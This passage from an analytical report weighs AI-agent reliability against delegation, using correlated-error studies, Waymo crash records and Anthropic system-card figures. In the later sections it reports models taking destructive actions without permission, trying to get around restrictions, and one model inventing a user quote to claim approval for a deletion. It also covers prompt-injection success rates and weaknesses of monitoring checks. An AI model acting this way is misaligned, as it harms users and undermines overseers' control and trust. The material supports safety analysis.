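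Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; without that program, the single-program average is about 173. Voting therefore protected well against accidentally choosing a bad program, but much less well against mistakes that good programs shared.

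### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models' answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

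Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure adjusts for the agreement expected when both models are accurate. Similarity is a problem for checking too, because models in the study were more generous when grading answers from models that resembled them. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

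These studies don't directly show how many errors a second model would miss. For that, one needs the correlation between two models' errors, ρ, which runs from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates q₁ and q₂:

accepted by both = q₁q₂ + ρ × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂))

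When both miss rates are 1%, ρ has almost the same effect as β. Recent estimates of ρ are well above 10%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and found correlations of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. With correlations from 0.26 to 0.46, two checks that each miss 1% would together miss between 0.27% and 0.47%. Adding the second model would therefore cut misses by a factor of two to four, compared with a hundred if the misses were independent. These figures are a rough guide, because the researchers measured the correlations on models that were wrong much more than 1% of the time.

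In two studies, using a second model from another company helped only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it lowered the correlation between the models' errors but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim, because that rate depended just as much on each model's accuracy. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave pairs of small models retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Two copies of one model both failed on 36% of tasks, compared with the 15% expected if they failed independently. When the second copy was replaced with another company's model, both failed on 33%, compared with an expected 14%. The second agent worked from the first one's output, which explains some of the overlap, but errors also coincided when the agents worked separately.

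Some pairs of models make errors that are only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while the average correlation among a group of other models was 0.90. A company can look for such a pair, but can't rely on finding one by luck.

### When a vote does worse than the best model

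If models share errors, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting didn't always select the correct answer.

The program that combines the answers can fail as well. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read chemical hazard statements from web pages. If the vote-counting program fails with probability v and the models outvote the truth with probability m, the system fails with probability

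v + (1 − v) × m

A program that fails 5% of the time keeps the overall failure rate at 5% or more, however many models vote. In the test, the vote was wrong once in 90 rounds, while the best model made no mistakes in 90 runs. The test covered only nine substances, so this is weak evidence that the best model is better than the vote, but it gives no reason to pay for three models instead of one.

Running the same model repeatedly tends to be even less worthwhile. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that averaging 30 estimates from a small model typically reduced its error by only 1–2%, whereas unbiased, independent estimates would have reduced it by 57–85%. Step-level voting did work on the million-move puzzle described earlier, where the model rarely repeated a mistake on the same move.

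### What each safeguard costs and when it stops helping

| Safeguard | Cost to the retailer | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and permission caps | Little, plus the legitimate work they block | Harm builds up from many permitted actions |
| Deterministic checks | A programmer's time, then almost nothing | The mistake doesn't break any rule that code can test |
| Backups and undo | Storage, and delays to some actions | Nobody notices in time, or the harm has left the system |
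| Second model | Another model call per refund, plus false alarms | Both models make the same mistake |
| Human review | $1 per refund, or $20,000 a month for all of them | Volume outgrows the staff, or reviewers stop looking closely |

Caps and deterministic checks should usually come first. A few lines of code can confirm that an order exists, that nobody has already refunded it and that the refund doesn't exceed the price. In earlier work that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, enforcing such rules took less than 10 milliseconds per action. A model's misunderstanding of a policy also doesn't carry over to the code, unless the programmer misread the policy too. But code can't verify that a customer really received a broken vase, so errors of judgment remain.

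Backups can also share a common cause of failure. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) explains that keeping copies in more than one Google region didn't help, and that a backup with another company saved the data. The same article, republished in 2026, adds that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account that May and took Railway offline, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion. At least one backup should therefore be with a different provider, under credentials the agent can't reach.

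A second model is most useful as a checker where code can't make the judgment and a person would cost too much. It should look up the order and policy itself, because if it reads only the first agent's summary, it will repeat any error in the summary. Its accuracy matters at least as much as who made it. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test misses shared errors when both models' answers are consistent but wrong.

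A person's errors may overlap less with a model's than another model's would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three AI models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1–0.3 as typical between human forecasters. A clerk who reads the agent's reasoning first may not be as independent, and people tend to check less carefully when errors are rare. The clerk's time is best spent on the expensive 1% of cases.

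The retailer can measure how often two checks miss the same errors by running 50 refunds known to be wrong through both. Suppose each check misses five. If the misses were independent, about one refund would get past both checks in every two such tests. If three get past both in a single test, adding the second check has reduced the misses only from five to three, and the retailer may do better to spend the money on a different kind of check. Even if none gets past both, the retailer can conclude only that the joint miss rate is probably below 6%, by the rule of three.

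Checks made after the fact can't help with some losses. If the agent emails a customer's records to a stranger, the retailer can't restore the customer's privacy from a backup, and a spending cap may not stop the email. The practical way to limit the damage is to give the agent access to one customer's records at a time, so that a mistake exposes one person rather than all of them.

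## Extending autonomy in stages: the record of driverless cars

A cap on refunds or on access to records is easy to set, but someone eventually has to decide whether to raise it. Operators of driverless cars have faced a similar decision for years as they expanded in stages to new cities and traffic conditions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the most useful record because it publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

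### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained the slow progress to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was close. But he said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there.

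Karpathy gave no data for this, but an example shows why later nines are hard. Suppose a car can't handle one situation that occurs every 1,000 miles and ten others that each occur every 100,000 miles. Solving the common one cuts failures about tenfold. The next big cut requires solving all the others, and engineers have to drive a hundred times as far to see an example of each. They may also need new methods, because they can't film thousands of police officers who wave a car forward and then disappear behind a truck, as they can film thousands of red lights. They have to simulate such scenes or build a model that can handle them without being trained on them.

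In this example, each nine takes more work than the last. The work per nine stays constant only if something offsets the increase, such as a larger fleet or a model that handles many rare situations at once. The march of nines is therefore a rule of thumb that has to be checked against the record.

### From test drivers to freeways

Waymo started with trained people behind the wheel. *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites a 2017 finding that the cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers. That rate was for the car and its test driver together, since the driver could take over.

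In October 2018, California gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel, as Hawkins (2018) reported in *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California*. Public driverless rides began in Phoenix in 2020, and two more cities followed. Each started with very few miles:

| City | First year | Driverless miles that year | Driverless miles in 2024 |
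|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.0 million |

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In November 2025, California let Waymo operate in the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The same month, Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways, where it had tested for years. Before an expansion, Waymo usually runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

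Waymo also checks every software release against its own acceptance criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. In one study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Nearly all of this evidence came from Waymo itself. Statistics from driverless service could only come after that service began. Waymo published its first crash comparison based purely on driverless miles in December 2023, when it was already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

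### What the crash figures show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were also in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human rate comes from police reports in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%.

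Teoh and colleagues instead took federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles (Waymo's analysis): Waymo / people | Difference | Police-reportable crashes per million miles (IIHS): Waymo / people | Difference |
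|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% | – | – |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 / 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result in the IIHS study is based on two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the study shows almost nothing about Austin. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and look much better.

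The weak result in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. The city is Waymo's best in the company's own analysis and one of its worst in the analysis by Teoh and colleagues, mainly because the human benchmarks differ. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Their human rate of injury crashes was 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of the 6.71 that Waymo used. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weak result might simply reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Waymo's crash rate of 0.67 would still be 47% below the human rate of 1.27, so the choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of the advantage but doesn't remove it.

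Critics also say that the average for human drivers, which includes drunk drivers, is too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that exceeding it doesn't make a car "safe". Nobody has good data on how far sober, attentive people drive, so a direct comparison isn't possible. The nearest substitute is a study Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment.

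Some of the advantage comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed vehicles were empty. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by a similar 82%.

Robotaxis could also add traffic. By Waymo's figures, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced (3.77/0.67) before injury crashes rose overall. That seems unlikely today, but the threshold would be much lower if the cars were compared with more careful human drivers.

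### Whether the nines came at a steady pace

The published figures don't show Waymo adding nines of reliability at a constant rate. Its injury crash rate was 85% lower than human drivers' over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, as techyes.pages.dev (2023) reported, and 73% lower at about 22 million, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. It was 82% lower at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. Waymo changed its cities and methods over this period, and each figure includes results from all earlier software, so the averages could hide real progress.

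In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. If it kept falling by the same proportion each year, a tenfold reduction would take almost six years. But the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so chance could explain the whole change.

Crash rates are also a poor way to measure nines of reliability, because other drivers cause most of Waymo's crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. If Waymo had eliminated all its own errors, its crash rate would have fallen by only about 16%.

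The mileage offers some support for Karpathy. Driverless miles grew from 56.7 million at the end of January 2025 to 271.3 million 17 months later, a rate equivalent to a tenfold increase about every two years. An error that becomes ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles to observe, so at this growth rate Waymo could gather the evidence for each new nine in roughly the same amount of time. But it would also expose people to ten times as much driving, so the number of failures would stay the same.

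### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge its effect on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the areas studied were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have included only about six fatal crashes.

Waymo's percentages imply that it had only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, apart from any for which it couldn't get the police report. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. The chance of none would be only one in 400, so a record with no fatal crashes would be much stronger evidence that the cars are safer. Waymo has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that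 distance is enough only if nobody dies.

The lower rate of serious crashes is encouraging, though it can't replace a count of deaths. It also doesn't measure safety on freeways, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, where speeds are usually lower.

### Failures that a crash rate misses

Waymo's first year of public freeway rides went badly, although it barely affected the company's crash statistics. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the early events, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the later ones.

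| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into work zones in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | – | Waymo updated the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
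| 1 October to 9 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 more incidents | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November |

In May, the software had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides again on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. In early November, another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard" because the zones contained workers and equipment.

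Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, and on 19 November it filed two recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned driving in closed lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Its remedy wasn't ready by the end of the month. The second concerned a fault in how cars respond to police directing traffic and followed a collision. Waymo had finished the update for that fault by 6 November.

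School buses are a similar case. NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed Waymo about a letter listing 19 incidents in which its cars had illegally passed stopped buses in Austin, and asked whether the company had stopped driving at those times, as requested. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Illegally passing a school bus doesn't affect the crash rate unless it causes a crash.

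Crash statistics also leave out most of the disruption driverless cars cause. Paoletto mentions that cars stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. The stops delayed people and could have delayed emergency vehicles even longer, but Waymo counts such a stop only if somebody hits the car.

All the cars run much the same software, so a single fault can put many of them in danger at once. The 13 freeway entries in April and May happened on three days. A person who misreads a row of cones endangers one car, but seven cars in a fleet can enter the same kind of closure in a day. Shared software also lets a company correct a fault across the fleet faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. In June, Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles within two weeks.

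### Tesla's route

Tesla has instead expanded by selling cars with driver-assistance software that their owners supervise, and it relies on fewer sensors than Waymo. Karpathy expects this approach to scale better, but he is not a neutral judge because he used to head the programme.

The IIHS study can't settle the matter because it compares only Waymo with human drivers. Other operators of driverless cars publish little or no mileage, so the study couldn't include them. Miles that Tesla owners drive with the software on wouldn't be comparable, because the owners prevent some crashes. If they catch 99 of every 100 errors that would cause a crash, the software would crash a hundred times as often without them. Supervised miles still help a company find rare situations, but to show that a car can drive alone, the company has to count every intervention and work out what would have happened without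 it.

### Stages for the refund agent

The retailer can copy Waymo's general approach while tying each stage more closely to evidence. Suppose it wants expected losses to stay below $200 a month, which is four wrong refunds of $50. By the rule of three, each run of refunds without a mistake supports a certain volume:

| Stage | Checked refunds without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate | Unsupervised refunds per month |
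|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves everything | None yet | Unknown | 0 |
| Small trial | 300 | 1% | 400 |
| Wider trial | 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,000 |
| Full volume | 15,000 | 0.02% | 20,000 |

Refunds above the cap still go to the clerk, and the drafts the clerk checks count towards the next stage. The $5,000 limit on a single refund stays in place throughout. The current agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, which gives it a 5% chance of completing 300 without a mistake, so it would probably never get past the small trial.

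The retailer should write the stopping rule before the trial starts, when nobody has a reason to argue for continuing. The rule could stop the agent after nine wrong refunds in a month. An agent exactly at the limit would trigger this by chance in about 2% of months, while one with three times that error rate would trigger it in about 84%. A second rule could stop the agent after three wrong refunds in a day, which an agent at the limit would reach by chance about once in eight years. That rule would catch a shared fault long before the end of the month. The retailer should also act on errors that do no harm, as Waymo did after its cars drove through work zones without hitting anyone.

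An operator can stop part of a system's work without stopping all of it. When Waymo stopped driving on freeways, it kept driving on city streets. After finding that its cars might not stop for a flooded lane, it restricted them in bad weather while it worked on a fix, according to an NHTSA recall notice. The retailer could likewise send only foreign-currency refunds back to the clerk.

Resuming a service should require as much evidence as starting it. Waymo's freeway entries happened on three days out of 38, or about one day in 13. With the same amount of freeway driving, Waymo would need about 38 days without an entry to show with 95% confidence that such days had become any rarer, and more than a year to show that they had become ten times rarer. It began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the update. It could have tested the fix in simulation and with drivers at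 the wheel, but 11 more incidents suggest that whatever testing it did wasn't enough.

An update can also make old evidence less relevant. Waymo pools software versions in its crash statistics because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it relies on pre-release checks to judge each new version. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but a good average can hide a bad new release. If the retailer changes only the rules for foreign currency, it can reset only that category, provided that a rerun of saved cases shows no change elsewhere. If its supplier replaces the model, every category should go back to the small trial until the new model has passed 3,000 fresh cases.

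### How far this carries over to software agents

Karpathy thinks that production software needs the same march of nines as driving, because a single mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Software engineering may even be harder, since it involves thousands of tasks rather than one. Patel suggested that progress could be faster in software because general models already recognise many unusual situations, so moving one into a new job might be more like taking a driverless car to a new city than inventing the car. Karpathy doubted that models generalise so easily. Waymo's freeway record gives his doubt some support, because its cars still had trouble with cones after years of freeway driving.

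Agents also act much faster than cars. Patel put the human error rate in driving at about one mistake every seven years. If a thousand copies of a coding agent each made one serious mistake in seven years of work, the company would face a serious mistake about every two and a half days. The company therefore has to limit the whole fleet as well as each copy.

In some ways, agents are easier to introduce gradually than driverless cars. Testing them on old complaints endangers nobody, and an agent that is unsure can usually leave a refund decision to the clerk, whereas a car that stops may block a road. Waymo's cars can also get help from remote staff, and Karpathy suspects that the staff do more than passengers realise, though he doesn't claim to know how Waymo works. The retailer likewise has to count the clerk's time as part of the cost of autonomy.

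Agents lack a record like Waymo's. Cars have a common unit of exposure, a human crash rate and a regulator that requires reports, but a company that buys a refund agent has no comparable data unless it collects its own. Even with federal reports, Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents and read their descriptions, and they warn that this can't continue as fleets grow. A retailer that goes from 400 refunds a month to 20,000 will have the same problem, so before each increase it should check that it can still find and count the agent's mistakes.

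## Judging whether reliability keeps pace with what is delegated

An agent's expected harm falls only if its error rate falls faster than the number of actions times the harm per error (N × C) grows. Checking this for real agents requires measuring all three quantities on at least two dates. Anthropic's models are a useful test case because the company has published figures relevant to each quantity, although nearly all the evidence is the company's account of its own products.

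### Whether destructive actions are becoming rarer

The steepest improvement is on a test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A model takes over a half-finished job on a simulated live system. The job is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to answer questions. The model fails if it does something destructive without permission, such as disrupting other users' work, or if it gives up before looking properly for a safe solution.

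*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card, gives the failure rates as 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced these models between November 2025 and April 2026, so the rate fell 31-fold, or about one and a half nines, in four and a half months. The failures include giving up too early as well as destructive actions. Mythos Preview did something destructive in 0.3% of cases and gave up too early in another 0.5%.

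Another test in the same card showed a much smaller improvement. Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut off each record just before the destructive action and let the models choose what to do next. Opus 4.6 chose a destructive action in 40–48% of cases and Mythos Preview in 18–25%. Mythos Preview's failure rate was about half that of Opus 4.6 in this test, compared with a tenth on simulated jobs. Neither test measures the error rate in ordinary work, because both put the model in situations that make mistakes more likely.

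The decline did not continue with the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a longer version of the replay test, in which each model could take up to eight actions. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally likely to do something destructive, and both were more likely to do so than the less capable Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to affect more, such as a shared database instead of one user's code. Anthropic called this an "apparent regression", though it flagged only 1–2% of sessions as destructive.

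For later models, Anthropic relied more on a general audit, in which other AI models put the new one through thousands of simulated situations and grade its behaviour. The results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. (The public versions of Mythos 5 and 5.1 are called Fable 5 and 5.1. They are the same models with stronger safeguards against misuse.)

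| Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 25.0% failures on simulated jobs |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 8.2% failures on simulated jobs |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.8% failures on simulated jobs |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | As likely to be destructive as Mythos Preview in replayed sessions, with larger effects |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Significantly less reckless in the audit, but ignored explicit limits slightly more than Mythos 5 |
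| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Slightly worse than Opus 5 overall, better than Mythos 5, and ignored explicit limits less than earlier models |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 probably improved on Mythos 5, but these results can't be converted into a percentage that continues the series from 25% to 0.8%. The comparison also stops before Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of the models. Opus 5 tried to get around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its replies, about as often as Mythos 5, and Fable 5.1 probably did so less often. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and quoted the user as saying something they had never written. At a rate of 0.01%, or one reply in 10,000, an agent that writes a hundred replies per session would try to get around a restriction in about one session in 100.

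### How much agents do without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median stretch of work between a request and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They then shortened somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users worked differently.

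People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had switched from approving each action to watching the agent work.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), although a mistake in a complex task is probably harder to spot. These percentages are rough because Claude classified the actions from data that didn't show what the companies did with the models' output.

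Later figures show people approving fewer actions themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, by default, users on most of its subscriptions would no longer have to approve each action in new sessions. Instead, a second AI system checks the actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps.

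Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that asking users for approval gave little protection. Users approved 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

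Taken at face value, these results imply that removing human approval can add proportionally less risk than it did at the retailer. The retailer's clerk had been catching nine in ten refund errors, so errors became ten times as costly on average when the clerk stopped checking. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, removing them lets through 16% more (100/86.4 = 1.16). Replacing the reviewers with a check that misses 11% cuts the number that get through to about an eighth.

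The real effect is probably smaller than the factor of eight found in the test, because testers working on someone else's project had less reason to be careful than people working on their own. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check, a factor of 2.6. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The programmer Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the 11% of dangerous commands the check missed would still have gone ahead.

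Agents are also doing more work in total. Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, more than doubled after late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models that are up to 30% faster than their predecessors and cost less to run, which makes it cheaper to give agents more work.

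### Why the best-behaved model carried the most risk

Anthropic gave three reasons why Mythos Preview, like the seasoned mountaineering guide it compared the model to, could be more careful than its predecessors and still pose more risk. Each corresponds to a part of the harm formula:

- A more capable model can do more damage when it misunderstands a request or pursues something it shouldn't. This raises the cost per error directly.
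- It often solves problems in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow. Fewer errors are then caught in time, which also raises the average cost.
- It is useful with more freedom and more powerful tools, so people have a reason to supervise it less. This raises both the number of actions and the cost of each error.

Harm can rise while a model's behaviour improves, but someone still has to check whether the behaviour did improve. Anthropic has some evidence that it did with Mythos Preview. The company saw more incidents with this model than with earlier ones, even though it judged the model less prone to reckless use of tools. It attributed the increase mostly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to worse behaviour in early versions.

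The company's overall risk ratings haven't improved either. In April it rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, but higher than before. By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. These ratings are judgements about catastrophes, so they can't show whether everyday losses are growing.

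### Three readings of the data

How fast harm is changing depends on which error rate one uses. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 about two months apart, which gives two periods of equal length and three possible readings:

- On simulated jobs, the failure rate fell to about a tenth between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.
- In replayed sessions, it fell by about half between the same two models.
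- Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, it stayed about the same.

The growth in the number of actions is uncertain too. If it doubles every six months, roughly as the share of GitHub projects with agents did, there will be 1.26 times as many actions after two months. If it doubles every month and a half, as Claude Code's user base did early in 2026, there will be 2.5 times as many. Neither projects nor users are the same thing as actions, so these are only a slow and a fast guess. With the cost per error held constant, expected harm changes over two months as follows:

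| Error rate | Slow growth in actions | Fast growth in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | Falls by 87% | Falls by 75% |
| Halves | Falls by 37% | Rises by 26% |
| Stays the same | Rises by 26% | Rises to 2.5 times |

In the first row, the harm per error would have to grow eightfold (with slow growth) or fourfold (with fast growth) to cancel the improvement. In the last row, total harm rises even if the harm per error stays the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's destructive actions had larger effects than its predecessor's.

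The decisive missing figure is therefore the average cost of an error in ordinary use, measured the same way on two dates. A small change in the mix of delegated actions could raise that average fourfold in two months. Suppose an irreversible error costs $10,000, a reversible one costs $10, and both kinds of action go wrong equally often. With 0.8% of actions irreversible, the average error costs about $90. If that share rose to 4%, the average would be about $410. Under fast growth, that increase would be enough to cancel a tenfold fall in the error rate, even though 96% of actions would still be reversible. Anthropic's 0.8% is a single measurement, so it doesn't show whether the share is rising or falling.

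A company can apply the same condition to its own plans without waiting for better public data. If a new model makes a third as many errors as the old one on the retailer's own complaints, the retailer can triple either the number of refunds or their average value and keep expected losses level, but doing both would triple those losses.

### Whether error rates will fall fast enough

Optimists can point to how quickly failure rates fall once a developer works on a particular problem. One example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, these attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against its successor, Opus 5, a more than eightfold drop. With the automatic check and other safeguards switched on, none succeeded against Opus 5. Few companies increase their use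 of agents eightfold between one model and the next, so improvements like this could easily outpace growth in use.

Attackers improve too, however, so an error rate can rise even when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic reported that in a test of coding agents, an automated attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.7% of attempts. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, or 18% when Anthropic added a filter for hidden instructions. The company considers this test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker's developers trained it on those scenarios.

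Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton are more pessimistic, because they found reliability lagging behind accuracy and expect each nine to be about as hard as the last. Suppose each nine takes a year. Harm then rises only if N × C grows more than tenfold a year, which means doubling faster than every 3.6 months. Claude Code's user base grew faster than that for a while, but few products can keep up such growth for long. So even if the Princeton group is right about nines, harm could still fall wherever delegation grows more slowly. In Anthropic's simulated jobs, progress was much faster than a nine a year, at least in the range from 25% to 0.8%, but these results are little evidence of how hard it is to get from 0.8% to 0.008%.

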